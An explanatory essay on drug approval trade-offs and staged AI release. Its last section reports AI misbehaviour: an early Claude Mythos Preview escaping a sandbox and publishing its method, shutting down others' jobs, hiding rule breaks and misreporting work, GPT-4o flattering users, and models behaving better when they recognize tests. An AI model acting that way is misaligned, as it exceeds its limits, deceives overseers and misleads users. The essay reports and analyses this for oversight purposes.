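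Doctors weighing three months of extra life against severe side effects might decide differently if an exaggerated result led them to expect five months. Accelerated approval selects for exaggerated results in the same way as stopping trials early for benefit, because sponsors apply when a small early trial has gone unusually well. The exaggeration is smaller when the true effect is so large that nearly every trial would have stopped early.

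When a committee stops a trial early because the treatment appears to work, it also stops collecting evidence on harms that take longer to appear. According to *Stopping guidelines for an effectiveness trial*, protocols commonly state how many interim looks at the data there will be and how the sponsor will control false positives, but they seldom state what balance of benefits and hazards would justify stopping.

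### Releasing now or waiting

So far, waiting has looked like a free source of information. It isn't free if the product works, because the people who would have benefited go without it. A simple model puts the two costs side by side. Suppose a trial will show in T years whether a drug works. The sponsor can release the drug now, or wait for the result and release it only if it works. The expected gain from releasing now is:

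p × b × T − (1 − p) × h × (T + L)

Here p is the probability that the drug works, b is the benefit per year of use if it does, and h is the harm per year of use if it doesn't. L is the extra time a failed drug stays on sale because the trial ran late or withdrawal was slow. The benefit of early release lasts only T years, since a drug that works would reach patients after that anyway. The harm lasts until the drug leaves the market.

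Here are two invented cases, with benefits and harms in years of life.

| | Drug for a fatal cancer | Preventive pill for healthy people |
|---|---|---|
| Users per year | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Chance that it works | 40% | 60% |
| Gain per user if it works | 0.5 years | 0.002 years |
| Loss per user if it doesn't | 0.05 years | 0.005 years |
| Wait for the trial | 3 years | 1 year |
| Extra time on sale if it fails | 2 years | 2 years |
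| Expected gain from releasing now | 6,000 years | 1,200 years |
| Expected loss from releasing now | 1,500 years | 6,000 years |
| Net result | 4,500 years gained | 4,800 years lost |

The cancer drug should go on sale now, even though it probably doesn't work, because early release is worthwhile at any chance of success above about 14 percent. The preventive pill probably works, but it should wait because it would need a chance of about 88 percent to justify early release. Its possible harm averages only 0.005 years of life lost per user, but that could mean one user in 5,000 dies 25 years early. A trial with 3,000 people on the pill would more likely than not have no such deaths.

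In these examples, easy withdrawal matters less than how much each patient stands to gain or lose. Even if the pill could be withdrawn as soon as the trial results came in, its expected loss would fall only to 2,000 years, which is still more than the gain. A failed cancer drug would have to stay on sale for 20 years in total before early release became a mistake. In closer cases, ease of withdrawal would decide whether to release early, and the record of late trials and contested withdrawals counts against doing so.

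The model is biased toward early release because it assumes that the trial will finish and give the right answer. If selling the drug prevents the trial from being completed, L has no limit, and doctors never find out whether to use the drug. The model also leaves out the possibility that a useless new drug displaces an old one that works, unless we include that loss in h.

Waiting makes sense only if the extra time will produce information that could change the decision. A few more months of the same trial would add little evidence about a very rare harm, because most of that evidence can only come from wide use. In *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control*, Ottaviani and Wickelgren (2024) study this problem in general form. Their regulator learns more about an activity only after it begins, when undoing it is costly, as when two merged companies have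 to split up again. They find that in some conditions the regulator does better to promise never to reopen the decision. Few people would want that promise for a drug, because it is much easier to stop selling a drug than to undo a merger. A one-time gene therapy is more like a merger, because it can't be reversed in patients who have already had it.

### Setting the error rate by disease

The two examples suggest that regulators should demand less proof for a fatal cancer than for a mild condition. In practice, regulators usually apply the same 2.5 percent significance threshold to both. In *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) calculated the threshold that would minimize expected harm to patients.

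The method estimates the harm to patients during the trial and after the decision. If the drug is useless, patients in the trial suffer its side effects, and so do future patients if it passes. If the drug works, patients in the control group miss out during the trial, and future patients miss out if it fails. The method weights each harm by its probability, then finds the trial size and threshold that give the lowest total. The figures for harm come from national data on how much healthy life each disease takes away.

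| Disease | Threshold that minimizes expected harm |
|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 27.9% |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 16.6% |
| Hypertensive heart disease | 8.1% |
| Usual standard, for comparison | 2.5% |
| Prostate cancer | 1.2% |

The approval standard is far too strict for pancreatic cancer and slightly too lenient for prostate cancer. About 1 percent of patients with advanced pancreatic cancer survived five years, and for them, approving a useless drug does much less harm than missing a cure.

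Suppose companies test 100 drugs for pancreatic cancer and 30 of them work. Under the usual threshold, with an 80 percent chance of detecting a drug that works, 24 working drugs pass along with about two useless ones. Under the looser 27.9 percent threshold, with a 90 percent chance of detection, 27 working drugs pass along with about 20 useless ones. Patients gain three more working drugs, and each trial needs fewer than half as many people, so it can finish sooner. But about two in five of the approved drugs do nothing, and neither doctors nor patients can tell which.

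That may still be a good trade for someone with months to live, but it depends heavily on the share of candidate drugs assumed to work. For advanced brain cancer, the same method gives a threshold of about 48 percent if that share is 35 percent, and about 19 percent if it is 20 percent. Looser rules could lower the share, because companies would have more reason to test drugs that they now drop. The result also depends heavily on weighing the harm of side effects correctly. If useless drugs were harmless, the method would justify approving most drugs after hardly any testing.

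Bayesian statisticians call the odds that a drug works a prior, and critics often object that priors are subjective. The FDA's draft guidance on Bayesian methods describes the prior as information from before the study. *Considering some anti-Bayesian arguments in the context of FDA draft guidance* (2026) supports that description, and the post points out that conventional trials already rely on such information when sponsors choose how many patients to enrol. Regulators could ask patients how serious errors would be. *Leveraging Patient Preference Information in Medical Device Clinical Trial Design* suggests that people with a serious, fast-moving disease and no good treatment may accept more uncertainty for earlier access, while people with a milder condition may prefer to wait. Even cancer patients are divided. *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* notes that many strongly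 want certainty that a drug will help them live longer, and that some would wait for it.

Accelerated approval relaxes the endpoint rather than the statistical threshold. Montazerhodjat and Lo point out that the FDA's descriptions of its faster routes do not mention a different threshold. The alternative would be to keep survival as the endpoint and accept a larger risk of a false positive. For a disease that kills within a year, this option deserves more attention than it gets, because the trial would at least measure what patients care about, and a statistician can calculate the risk of a false positive but not the risk that an unvalidated surrogate endpoint is wrong.

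### Approval with the option to withdraw

Montazerhodjat and Lo treat approval as the end of the decision. Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani (2018), in *Regulation with Experimentation*, add a second stage, in which evidence keeps arriving after release and the regulator can still withdraw the product. Their regulator starts with some belief q that the product is good and updates it as results come in. The best policy has three thresholds:

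- If q falls to s while the product is still in testing, give up on it.
- If q rises to S, release it.
- If q falls to z after release, withdraw it.

The withdrawal threshold z lies between the other two. Suppose a good product does one unit of good a month and a bad one does one unit of harm, so that the regulator breaks even at q = 50 percent. The thresholds might then be 20 percent for giving up, 35 percent for withdrawal and 80 percent for release. A product at 60 percent would stay on the market if it had already been released, but a new product at 60 percent would not yet be released. This difference makes sense in the model, though people often complain that such decisions by regulators are inconsistent. Before release, the regulator can learn more without exposing the public. After release, withdrawal is final, so it is worth keeping a doubtful product for a while in case better news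 arrives.

In the model, the company earns the same income whether the product is good or bad. Without regulation, it would therefore release the product without testing and never withdraw it. The regulator can set the thresholds for release and withdrawal, or make the company liable for harm, but the company still decides how long to keep paying for tests. If a good product would benefit society far more than it earns the company, the company gives up on testing too early, and the regulator should encourage it to continue by easing the thresholds and not imposing liability. If the company would capture most of the benefit, it has plenty of reason to keep testing, perhaps too much, and liability can restrain it.

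Henry and colleagues apply this to Covid-19. Because a vaccine's benefit to society far exceeded its maker's profit, they conclude that regulators should approve vaccines earlier and leave more of the learning until after release, and that governments should lift the makers' liability. Several governments did grant vaccine makers legal protection.

This is the best theoretical case for early release, but it depends on what happens afterward. In the model, learning can be slower after release than before, but someone must still be learning, the results must be public, and the regulator must act on them. Henry and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring drugs after approval is hard and that this hinders timely withdrawal. Monitoring worked fairly well for harms from the Covid vaccines, but confirmatory trials have provided evidence about benefits less reliably. The less a regulator expects to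 learn after release, the less the option to withdraw is worth, and the more testing it should want beforehand.

### Years of life gained from earlier cancer drugs

Cancer drugs are the best test of these arguments because researchers have estimated how many years of life accelerated approval has added. The best-known estimate is 263,000 years across 69 treatments approved between 2006 and 2022, from a study summarized in Johnson & Johnson's *Life years gained from the FDA accelerated approval program in oncology*. *The Accelerated Approval Program for Oncology Drugs* (2024), a commentary from the National Pharmaceutical Council, an industry research group, gives a range of 148,000 to 368,000 years for about 911,000 patients, depending on the assumptions.

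*Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* estimates a gain of 76,164 years for patients on Medicare who took drugs approved between 2012 and 2020. The gain per patient is larger in the second study, though the two totals differ widely.

| | Industry-funded study | Medicare study |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with early access | 911,000 | 178,708 |
| Years of life gained | 263,000 | 76,164 |
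| Average gain per patient | 3.5 months | 5.1 months |

Most of the gap therefore comes from the number of patients. Some of that difference is legitimate, since the industry-funded study covers all ages and more years. Medicare patients account for more than half of US cancer diagnoses, so doubling the Medicare total gives a rough national figure of 150,000 years, close to the bottom of the industry range. The Medicare researchers criticize the other study for taking its patient numbers from a private database without giving details, and for leaving out 47 percent of eligible approvals. BioCentury's *Quantifying impact of accelerated approval on life extension* (2024) also calls the 263,000 figure "far from firm" but argues that the true number is almost certainly higher.

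For breast cancer the estimates conflict much more. The Medicare study credits early access with 1,648 years for 31,245 patients, or less than three weeks each. *Clinical Benefits of the Accelerated Approval Program in Oncology*, a conference abstract, credits it with nearly 160,000 years for 233,305 patients, or about eight months each. The abstract covers ten breast cancer therapies and the Medicare study covers six approved uses, so they don't measure quite the same thing. Even so, a thirteenfold difference per patient means that either at least one estimate is badly wrong or a few drugs account for the gap.

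The Medicare researchers estimated these years from trial results. For each drug, they fitted a curve to the median survival in each group of a trial, then multiplied the difference in average survival by the number of patients who took the drug before its conversion or withdrawal. They assumed that patients die at a constant rate, which gives an exponential curve. On that curve, raising median survival from 10 months to 13 adds about 4.3 months to the average, because a few patients live for a very long time. If fewer patients actually live that long, the gain is smaller.

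Other choices affect the estimate in both directions. The researchers counted any survival difference in a drug's favour, even if chance could explain it, which probably inflates the total. They counted nothing for drugs without survival data or for years lived after 2022, which reduces it. They left out quality of life and side effects, and assumed that older patients in ordinary clinics did as well as patients in trials.

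The study's most important assumption is that, without accelerated approval, patients would have waited until the date of conversion for the drug. But selling a drug slows its confirmatory trial. If a trial would take three years with the drug off the market and four and a half with it on sale, the study counts 18 months of delay caused by accelerated approval as time gained. When the researchers capped early access at 17 months, the typical length of a confirmatory trial, the cost to Medicare fell from about $263,000 per year of life to about $179,000. On the other hand, some small companies could not have afforded the trial without the early sales.

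Estimates of the harm from delay have a similar weakness. *The importance of greater speed in drug development for advanced malignancies* multiplies the survival gain from each successful drug by the number of patients who could take it. It estimates that approving nivolumab a year sooner for one type of lung cancer could have added about 12,000 years of life in North America. That assumes every eligible patient gets the drug. It also counts only drugs that worked, and a regulator deciding whether to hurry doesn't yet know which drugs will work.

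The Medicare study does include the failures, and its results are very uneven. Three approvals, two for lung cancer and one for melanoma, produced 68 percent of all the years of life gained. Of the 90 approvals, 41 produced no gain and four appear to have shortened lives. Fewer than half the patients took a drug that later proved to extend survival. The National Pharmaceutical Council's commentary fairly notes that failing to beat the existing treatment is different from not working at all. But patients already had the existing treatment, so getting such a drug early did not help them live longer.

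These results fit the cancer example better than they fit a general argument for speed. A few drugs with large benefits can make up for many that do nothing, provided the useless ones do little harm and don't stay on sale for long. The trend on the second condition is poor. In 2020, about 26 percent of the Medicare patients with early access took drugs that the FDA or the sponsor later withdrew, compared with 17 percent over the whole period.

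A regulator could keep most of the benefit while approving fewer useless drugs if it could recognize the big successes in advance. Kaltenboeck and colleagues interviewed people from drug companies, insurers and patient groups, among others, who thought the best sign was a large effect on the surrogate. The interviewees were wary of small effects, and of companies that turn to accelerated approval after failing to get regular approval. If they are right, the strongest candidates for early release are drugs with early results far better than those of existing treatment, and patients lose much less by waiting for the trial when the early advantage is slight.

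## How companies, deadlines and politics shorten review

Even a regulator that wants to release only the most promising drugs early depends on companies to decide which drugs to test, when to apply and how fast to finish the later trials. It also works under deadlines and hears from patients and politicians who want drugs sooner. Some of these pressures reduce the evidence behind an approval, while others only reduce the time reviewers have to read it.

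### What a sponsor earns by selling early

Suppose the kidney pill could earn $200 million a year for ten years, counted from the day its sponsor could first get accelerated approval. The confirmatory trial costs $100 million, and if it fails, the pill leaves the market at once. The table shows the sponsor's total profit in millions of dollars.

| | Pill works | Pill does not work |
|---|---|---|
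| Finish the trial in three years, then sell | 1,300 | −100 |
| Sell now, finish the trial in three years | 1,900 | 500 |
| Sell now, finish the trial in five years | 1,900 | 900 |

Selling early is worth an extra $600 million to the sponsor whether or not the pill works. Finishing the trial two years late costs the sponsor nothing if the pill works and earns it $400 million if it doesn't. The table assumes that sales are the same in both cases until the pill fails its trial. That is close to what happened with cancer drugs, which gained nearly all their extra prescriptions before conversion to regular approval.

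Some companies move quickly from accelerated to full approval. By February 2024, Merck had converted 14 of the 18 accelerated approvals for different uses of its cancer drug Keytruda. Anbil (2026) reports in *Here's How FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway Has Evolved Since '24* that the median conversion took 2.6 years, about six months less than the industry median. A rich company with a drug that works has little to fear from the result of a confirmatory trial, and conversion removes the threat of losing the approval. Companies that doubt their own drugs have the strongest incentive to delay.

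### When a useless drug is worth testing

A sponsor also chooses whether to run a trial, and it usually knows more about its drug than the regulator does. *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2022) treats that choice as a bet. In its example, a trial costs $10 million and a useless drug has a 5 percent chance of passing. If approval is worth $100 million, a company that knows its drug is useless loses $5 million on average by testing it, so it doesn't run the trial. If approval is worth $1 billion and the statistical test stays the same, the company gains $40 million on average. If companies then tested 20 useless drugs for every one that works, and the trial had an 80 percent chance of detecting a drug that works, 56 percent of the approved drugs would be useless.

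Write C for the cost of the trials, R for the profit from approval and α for the chance that a useless drug passes. Testing a useless drug loses money only if:

α × R < C, or α < C/R

In a second paper, Bates, Jordan and colleagues (2023), in *Incentive-Theoretic Bayesian Inference for Collaborative Science*, use the company's decision to pay for a trial as evidence about the drug. A company that expects at least to break even must believe its chance of approval is C/R or more. The chance that its drug is useless and passes anyway is at most α. Dividing one by the other gives a limit on how many approved drugs are useless:

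share of approvals that are useless ≤ α × R/C

Setting a useless drug's chance of approval (α) at a quarter of C/R, the cost of the trials divided by the drug's worth, keeps the share of approved drugs that are useless to 25 percent or less. The regulator needs to know C and R, but it doesn't need its own estimate of how many drugs work. For trials that cost $50 million and a drug worth $1 billion, α should be about 1.25 percent. Requiring two successful trials gives a useless drug about a 0.06 percent chance of approval, so Bates and colleagues think the FDA could relax its standard for ordinary drugs. They think the same standard is too loose for a drug worth $100 billion.

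The 2022 paper works out what a company could expect to earn by spending $50 million to test a placebo.

| Rule for approval | Chance that a placebo passes | Approval worth $1 billion | $10 billion | $100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two trials, both succeed | 0.0625% | −$49 million | −$44 million | $13 million |
| One trial with a strong result | 0.5% | −$45 million | $0 | $450 million |
| Two trials, either succeeds | 4.94% | −$1 million | $444 million | $4.9 billion |

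The last rule is a rough model of the aducanumab decision, and Bates and colleagues acknowledge that it is looser than the FDA's usual practice. The results also apply to Montazerhodjat and Lo's proposal to accept a 27.9 percent false positive rate for pancreatic cancer drugs. At that rate, a $50 million trial of a useless drug would be profitable on average if approval were worth more than about $180 million. Companies have many weak candidates to try, since by one estimate they abandon 30,000 for every drug that enters phase III.

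The model leaves out some checks on companies. Insurers can refuse to pay, patients can sue, and a company can lose its reputation. Aducanumab's sales, for instance, fell far short of Biogen's hopes. Companies also seldom know for certain that a drug is useless.

The model is too optimistic about accelerated approval in another respect, because it accounts for drugs that pass trials by luck but not for misleading endpoints. Suppose a cancer drug shrinks tumours but doesn't help patients live longer. It has about an 80 percent chance of passing a trial that measures shrinkage, so a $50 million trial pays if approval is worth more than about $63 million. A stricter significance threshold hardly helps, because the effect on tumours is real.

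Stricter approval thresholds deter weaker products, but they also keep out some effective drugs that would earn little, such as those for rare diseases. Hossain, Chen and Chen (2025) show this in *Strategic Hypothesis Testing*, using a model in which companies choose whether to run a trial and how large to make it. For three categories of drugs, they find that the usual 0.05 threshold suits a product with median revenue, a conclusion more favorable to current practice than that of Bates and colleagues.

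A regulator could also tie profit to evidence in stages. In *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation*, Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas (2026) score the evidence for a drug so that a useless one has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching a score of 20, and at most a 1 in 100 chance of ever reaching 100. A company that spent $50 million might then be allowed to earn up to $500 million when its drug reached 20 and up to another $2.5 billion when it reached 100. If the drug is useless, each reward is worth at most $25 million on average, so the company can't expect a profit however it times its applications. The FDA can't offer such a deal because it has no power over prices or profits. Medicare did tie payment for aducanumab to evidence in a similar way, by agreeing to pay only for patients in approved studies.

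### Review deadlines

Since the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, companies have paid fees that help fund the FDA's reviews. In return, the agency has committed itself to deadlines that it negotiates with the industry, including goals of ten months for standard review and six months for priority review. The agency can meet a deadline by refusing a drug, so in principle deadlines don't favour approval.

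A reviewer who still has doubts in the ninth month has to settle them quickly, refuse a drug that may be good, or miss the deadline. Everyone notices a late decision immediately, but an overlooked side effect may take years to appear.

According to *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*, a research review, Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn found that FDA approvals after the 1992 law bunched up just before the deadlines. Those last-minute approvals were also associated with more safety problems once the drugs were on sale.

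The bunching is good evidence that deadlines change when the FDA decides. The safety finding is harder to interpret, because reviewers may finish easy applications early and use all the available time on difficult ones, and difficult drugs would probably have more safety problems even if reviewers never hurried. Drugs approved shortly after their deadlines were probably difficult cases too, so they make a better comparison than drugs approved early.

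The Center for Science in the Public Interest (CSPI 2026), a consumer group critical of fast review, cites a study of drugs approved between 1997 and 2014. Drugs that went through the FDA's faster programmes had a 38 percent higher rate of safety-label changes after approval. But these programmes cover serious diseases, for which doctors accept more toxic drugs, and some of the programmes allow approval on less evidence. We therefore can't tell from this figure how much harm came from reviewing the applications faster.

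### The race to be first

Suppose two companies have similar drugs for the same cancer, and the market is worth $600 million a year. If one drug arrives a year before the other, its maker has the whole market for that year instead of half, and earns an extra $300 million. Doctors may also keep prescribing the drug they know. If the first drug becomes the standard treatment, the second has to show a meaningful advantage over it to qualify for accelerated approval. So a company that would prefer to wait for better data has to consider what its rival will do, as AI developers do before a release.

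Merck and Daiichi Sankyo were in such a race with ifinatamab deruxtecan, a drug for small cell lung cancer. They applied for accelerated approval based on how often tumours responded in a phase II trial, and expected a decision by 10 October 2026. The FDA told them that the results were not enough. In September they withdrew the application and so lost their lead over several competitors, Fidler (2026) reports in *Merck, Daiichi end plans to seek speedy approval of lung cancer ADC*. Similar drugs were already showing signs of becoming the new standard treatment.

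The FDA refused approval in this case despite competition and an approaching deadline. Reviewers may have been more demanding because Zepzelca, which had won accelerated approval for the same kind of cancer on the same kind of evidence, had failed its confirmatory trial in June. One refusal can't show how often the FDA resists such pressure, but it does show that a company seeking approval on early data can be turned down.

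### Patients who cannot wait

Patients have a stronger moral claim than companies when they press for faster approval. Someone with a fatal disease risks both taking a bad drug and dying before a good one arrives. Officials face neither risk, and they are more likely to be criticized for approving a harmful drug than for delaying a useful one, since nobody can name the patients the useful drug would have saved. On this view, the patient should decide how much uncertainty to accept.

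*Ethics as if Your Life Depended on It* makes this case by citing the economist Sam Peltzman, who concluded in 1973 that the 1962 amendments had slowed the arrival of new drugs without measurably improving safety, and had left consumers worse off overall. But Congress also wanted to keep ineffective drugs off the market, and safety figures can't show whether it succeeded.

Patients can weigh a risk only if someone has measured it. A person with pancreatic cancer may reasonably take a drug with a 30 percent chance of working, but the next patient would like to know whether it worked. If everyone can get the drug outside a trial, doctors may find out late or never. Other people also pay for the drug through insurance and taxes. The patients' argument is a good reason to accept a larger chance of error for fatal diseases, but a much weaker reason to release drugs without a plan for finding out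 whether they work.

### The Commissioner's National Priority Voucher

In June 2025 the FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, announced a programme that would review applications in one to two months instead of 10 to 12. A company could get a voucher for the faster review if its product served one of five national priorities: responding to a public health crisis, offering an innovative treatment, meeting a large medical need, moving manufacturing to the United States, or making medicine more affordable.

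FDA's *Commissioner's National Priority Voucher (CNPV) Pilot Program* describes how the agency planned to shorten review without reducing the evidence. Companies would send in parts of the application early, so reviewers could start before the rest was ready. Reviewers would also read faster and talk to companies more often. The review team would still reach its own recommendation, then discuss it with a council of senior officials. The relevant FDA centre would make the final decision under the same legal standards as for any other drug.

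The agency awarded 22 vouchers between October 2025 and May 2026. Recipients included a gene therapy for deafness, a pancreatic cancer drug and an antibiotic to be made in America. On 6 November 2025 it gave vouchers to obesity drugs from two rivals, Eli Lilly and Novo Nordisk, and approved both the following spring, less than two weeks apart.

Critics objected first to the way the FDA chose the drugs. CSPI found that ten of the 22 came from companies that had made pricing deals with the White House. The FDA published its selection criteria only in January 2026, after it had chosen 18 of the drugs, and CSPI found no stated reason for 13 of the awards. In April President Trump ordered the agency to give vouchers to suitable psychedelic drugs, and six days later it announced three. Congress had created the FDA's older priority review programmes and set their rules, but it had no part in this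 one. Jake Auchincloss, a Democratic congressman, called the programme "shrouded in secrecy", according to BioSpace's *9 Months In, FDA’s New Priority Voucher Program Still Clouded With Uncertainty*.

Affordability was an official criterion, so a pricing deal doesn't prove that a company bought its voucher. But a drug's price has nothing to do with how long reviewers need to check its safety. The programme gave the government something valuable to trade for lower prices, and the burden fell partly on reviewers and on other companies waiting in the queue.

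By December 2025 FDA staff were also telling reporters that the programme was becoming political (Al-Faruque, *This Week*, 2025). RAPS reported that Peter Stein, a former head of the agency's Office of New Drugs, called the timetable almost "an insult to the FDA reviewers". CSPI cites news reports that the dermatology division had to work only on one voucher drug and still asked for more time. Sanofi reportedly asked to take its diabetes drug out of the programme because a political appointee had interfered with the review.

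The council's membership worried critics. Makary chaired it and took part in its discussions of review problems, though he did not vote on whether to approve a drug. Its members included senior officials who reported to him. Reviewers' background material was due only three to five days before a meeting, and the meeting took place a week or two before the target date for a decision, which left little time to investigate a new question.

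The programme sped up some approvals. McGovern (2026) reports in *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program* that several drugs arrived at least eight months sooner. CSPI calculated that the first seven approvals came an average of 102 days after the vouchers. The FDA's target of one or two months ran from the application, not the voucher, so this average doesn't show that the agency missed it. The times also varied widely. One cancer drug won approval three days after its voucher, so most of its review must have taken place beforehand.

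Makary left the FDA in May 2026, and the agency has awarded no vouchers since. On 12 November Reuters reported that the FDA had shelved the voucher programme. According to the report, the agency was still accepting applications but not acting on them, and its career scientists had regained control of the timetable for the nine drugs still in the programme. The health department disputes this and says the pilot is continuing while the FDA studies comments from a public hearing in June.

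By then the FDA had approved 12 of the 22 drugs, five of them after Makary left. One of those five was the pancreatic cancer drug, daraxonrasib, which the council had not examined. It went through the FDA's existing process for cancer drugs on a schedule typical of breakthrough treatments. At least nine of the 22 drugs had already qualified for another fast or special programme, so some of the most urgent ones probably didn't need the voucher.

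### Less evidence or less time to read it

User-fee deadlines and the voucher did not formally change the evidence required. Sponsors and rivals push for earlier applications, which contain less evidence, and patients push the FDA to accept them. Politicians have both sped up review and tried to reduce the evidence required. The voucher moved favoured drugs to the front of the review queue, and the White House tried to remove the two-month follow-up for Covid vaccines, which would have left less known about them.

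Reviewing the evidence faster is usually a less harmful way to save time than shortening the trial. Eight months is a long time to a patient with pancreatic cancer, and if reviewers can do the same work in two, the patient gets the drug sooner with nothing lost. Extra staff can make that possible, but they can't show what a drug does after three years if the trial lasted one.

Reviewers question a company's conclusions as well as confirm them. FDA staff found serious weaknesses in the cases for aducanumab and hydroxychloroquine by re-examining existing results. That work required no more patients, but it did require time to question the data. If a deadline prevents it, the FDA approves the drug knowing less than it could have learned from the application.

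Nobody has yet shown that a voucher led the FDA to approve a bad drug, but the first approval under a voucher came only in December 2025, and serious harms can take longer than that to appear. Damage to other reviews may be even harder to see, because when a whole division works on one company's drug, the delay falls on patients waiting for other drugs.

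## How AI models are released in stages, and how far the comparison with drugs holds

AI companies largely decide for themselves which tests a new model must pass, how long to watch it, and when more people may use it. The FDA makes these decisions for drugs. The bigger AI companies widen access in steps, an approach known as staged release. In April 2026 one of them, Anthropic, announced Claude Mythos Preview but gave it only to selected organizations, not the public, mainly because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws in software.

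### The steps of a release

An AI company starts testing a model while still training it. Staff then use it in their own work, outside evaluators examine it, and selected partners try it. Next, the company releases it to the public, often to a small share of users first. After that, the company watches for problems that would make it withdraw or replace the model. The steps can overlap, and minor updates get fewer checks.

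| Step | Who used Mythos Preview | When, in 2026 | What Anthropic learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests during training | No users yet | Before 24 February | It sometimes got around network limits to shortcut a task |
| 24-hour review | A small testing group | Before wider internal use | No sign of hidden goals, but some invented work |
| Use inside the company | Anthropic's staff | From 24 February | A few dozen significant incidents |
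| Outside evaluators | Government bodies and other groups | Before 7 April | It could attack a small, weakly defended network by itself |
| Selected partners | About 50 organizations, then about 150 more | Announced 7 April and 2 June | It found more than 10,000 serious software flaws |
| The public | Nobody | Not planned | |

Anthropic used to let staff work with a new model as soon as it judged a version ready. It added a 24-hour review for this model because the model's ability had jumped sharply during training. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), its main safety report on the model, describes about a dozen parallel sets of tests. Staff replayed a week of real coding requests, and security specialists pressed the model to steal its own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The model refused, and wider internal use began on 24 February.

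The worst behaviour appeared after that. In one test, an early version followed an instruction to escape from a sealed-off computer and send a researcher a message. Then, without being asked, it posted details of its escape method on several public websites. When another researcher asked it to stop one evaluation job, it shut down everyone's similar jobs despite a warning to be careful. In rare cases it broke a rule and tried to hide this. Anthropic changed the training in response and saw no such severe incidents with the final version. It admits it did not know how risky the early versions were when it gave them to staff.

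Anthropic gives several reasons why the review missed these problems. Its automated tests could not imitate the long working sessions where they arose, a small group of testers could not supply the variety of real work, and a one-day limit encouraged people to look for blatant failures. The cover-ups might have been missed simply because they were rare. They occurred in fewer than 1 in 100,000 interactions, so by the rule of three, reviewers would have needed at least 300,000 interactions for a 95 percent chance of seeing one.

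Anthropic says Mythos Preview was the best-behaved model it had released, but probably also the one with the greatest risk of this kind. People give a more capable model harder work and wider access, and watch it less closely. Similarly, a drug with fewer side effects per patient can do more total harm if doctors give it to many more people.

### How Anthropic chose who came next

The internal stage lasted six weeks before Anthropic announced its partner programme, although many partners had already had the model for several weeks. Anthropic's safety policy did not require it to withhold the model from the public. According to the announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), the first users included Apple, Google, Microsoft, the Linux Foundation and more than 40 other organizations that maintain important software. They could use the model only for defensive security work. Anthropic promised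 a public report within 90 days.

The first results came after 45 days, when an update also headed *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws rated high or critical. Eleven days later, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more organizations in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and health care. Anthropic picked organizations where a successful attack on their software could cause a catastrophe, and each had to meet its security requirements. In October it moved the partners into a programme that has three levels of access for security professionals and also covers newer models.

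In a drug trial, the results of one phase determine whether the next begins. Here, the partners' results showed that the model was useful, but Anthropic announced no minimum observation period and no result that would have stopped the expansion. General release depended instead on better safeguards against misuse. In June the company said that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had good enough safeguards.

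Delaying the model also gave software owners time to repair flaws it could exploit, whereas delaying a drug doesn't make patients any healthier. The benefit of the delay therefore depends on how fast the owners make repairs. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to the maintainers of open-source software, who had fixed 75. Some asked the company to slow its reporting. It was still early in the usual 90 days for fixing a flaw, but Anthropic expected many rivals to have similar models within 6 to 12 months.

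### Output that people cannot judge by reading

A pill has to be judged by its results, because nobody can tell whether it works by looking at it. A reader can check some model output directly, such as a short summary or a translation, but as models take on harder work, more of their output also has to be judged by its results.

Mythos Preview scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects and rated 6,202 of the software flaws it found as high or critical. Outside security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic, checked 1,752 of these by trying to reproduce them. They found that 90.6 percent were real, but only 62.4 percent were high or critical. Someone who trusted the ratings would have been wrong about more than a third of the flaws checked, and might not have noticed, because a well-written report of a minor flaw can look much like a report of a dangerous one.

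A security firm can test a reported flaw fairly quickly, but other output takes longer to check. During the 24-hour review, an early version of the model reported steps it had not carried out and submitted mathematical proofs despite signs that it knew they were wrong. Its skill made these problems harder to spot. For a business plan or advice about a marriage, the only real test may be what happens over the following months. A short observation period reveals least about these uses, because people can't make up for it by reading the output more carefully.

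### The flattering GPT-4o update

OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, a model in its chatbot ChatGPT, on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had about 500 million users, according to Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong*.

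According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company could see by Sunday that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI did not say how many people had acted on bad advice, so the size of the harm is unknown.

The update had passed OpenAI's usual checks and scored well on standard tests. OpenAI had also run an A/B test, in which a small number of users get the new version and the company compares their reactions with other users'. The users who got the update liked it. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for flattery in its release process, and it released the update because of the users' reactions.

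An A/B test is close to a randomized trial, and AI companies can run one far more cheaply than drug companies can. This one failed because OpenAI used approval as a surrogate endpoint for helpfulness, and flattery raises approval without helping anyone. For the update, OpenAI had also added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the signals used to train the model. A larger test of the same kind would only have measured approval more precisely. In its first statement, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" (quoted in Willison, 2025).

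OpenAI said afterwards that it would add tests for flattery, treat bad behaviour as a reason to block a release, and sometimes let volunteers try a model first. Volunteers may like being flattered too, so this stage would help most if someone tracked what they did with the model's advice.

### When a model recognizes the test

AI companies also rely on benchmarks, fixed sets of scored tasks. Like any surrogate, a benchmark can mislead, and it can also become too easy. Anthropic tested Mythos Preview on 35 security challenges from a well-known benchmark, and the model solved all of them on every attempt, so the result gives little indication of how much further its abilities go.

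An AI model may behave better when it treats a situation as a test, whereas measuring a tumour does not make it shrink. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that an earlier Anthropic model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was much better than its predecessors at recognizing tests, which made it harder for researchers to tell whether it was well behaved or only acted that way when it seemed to be under observation. The nearest equivalent in a drug trial is a failure of blinding.

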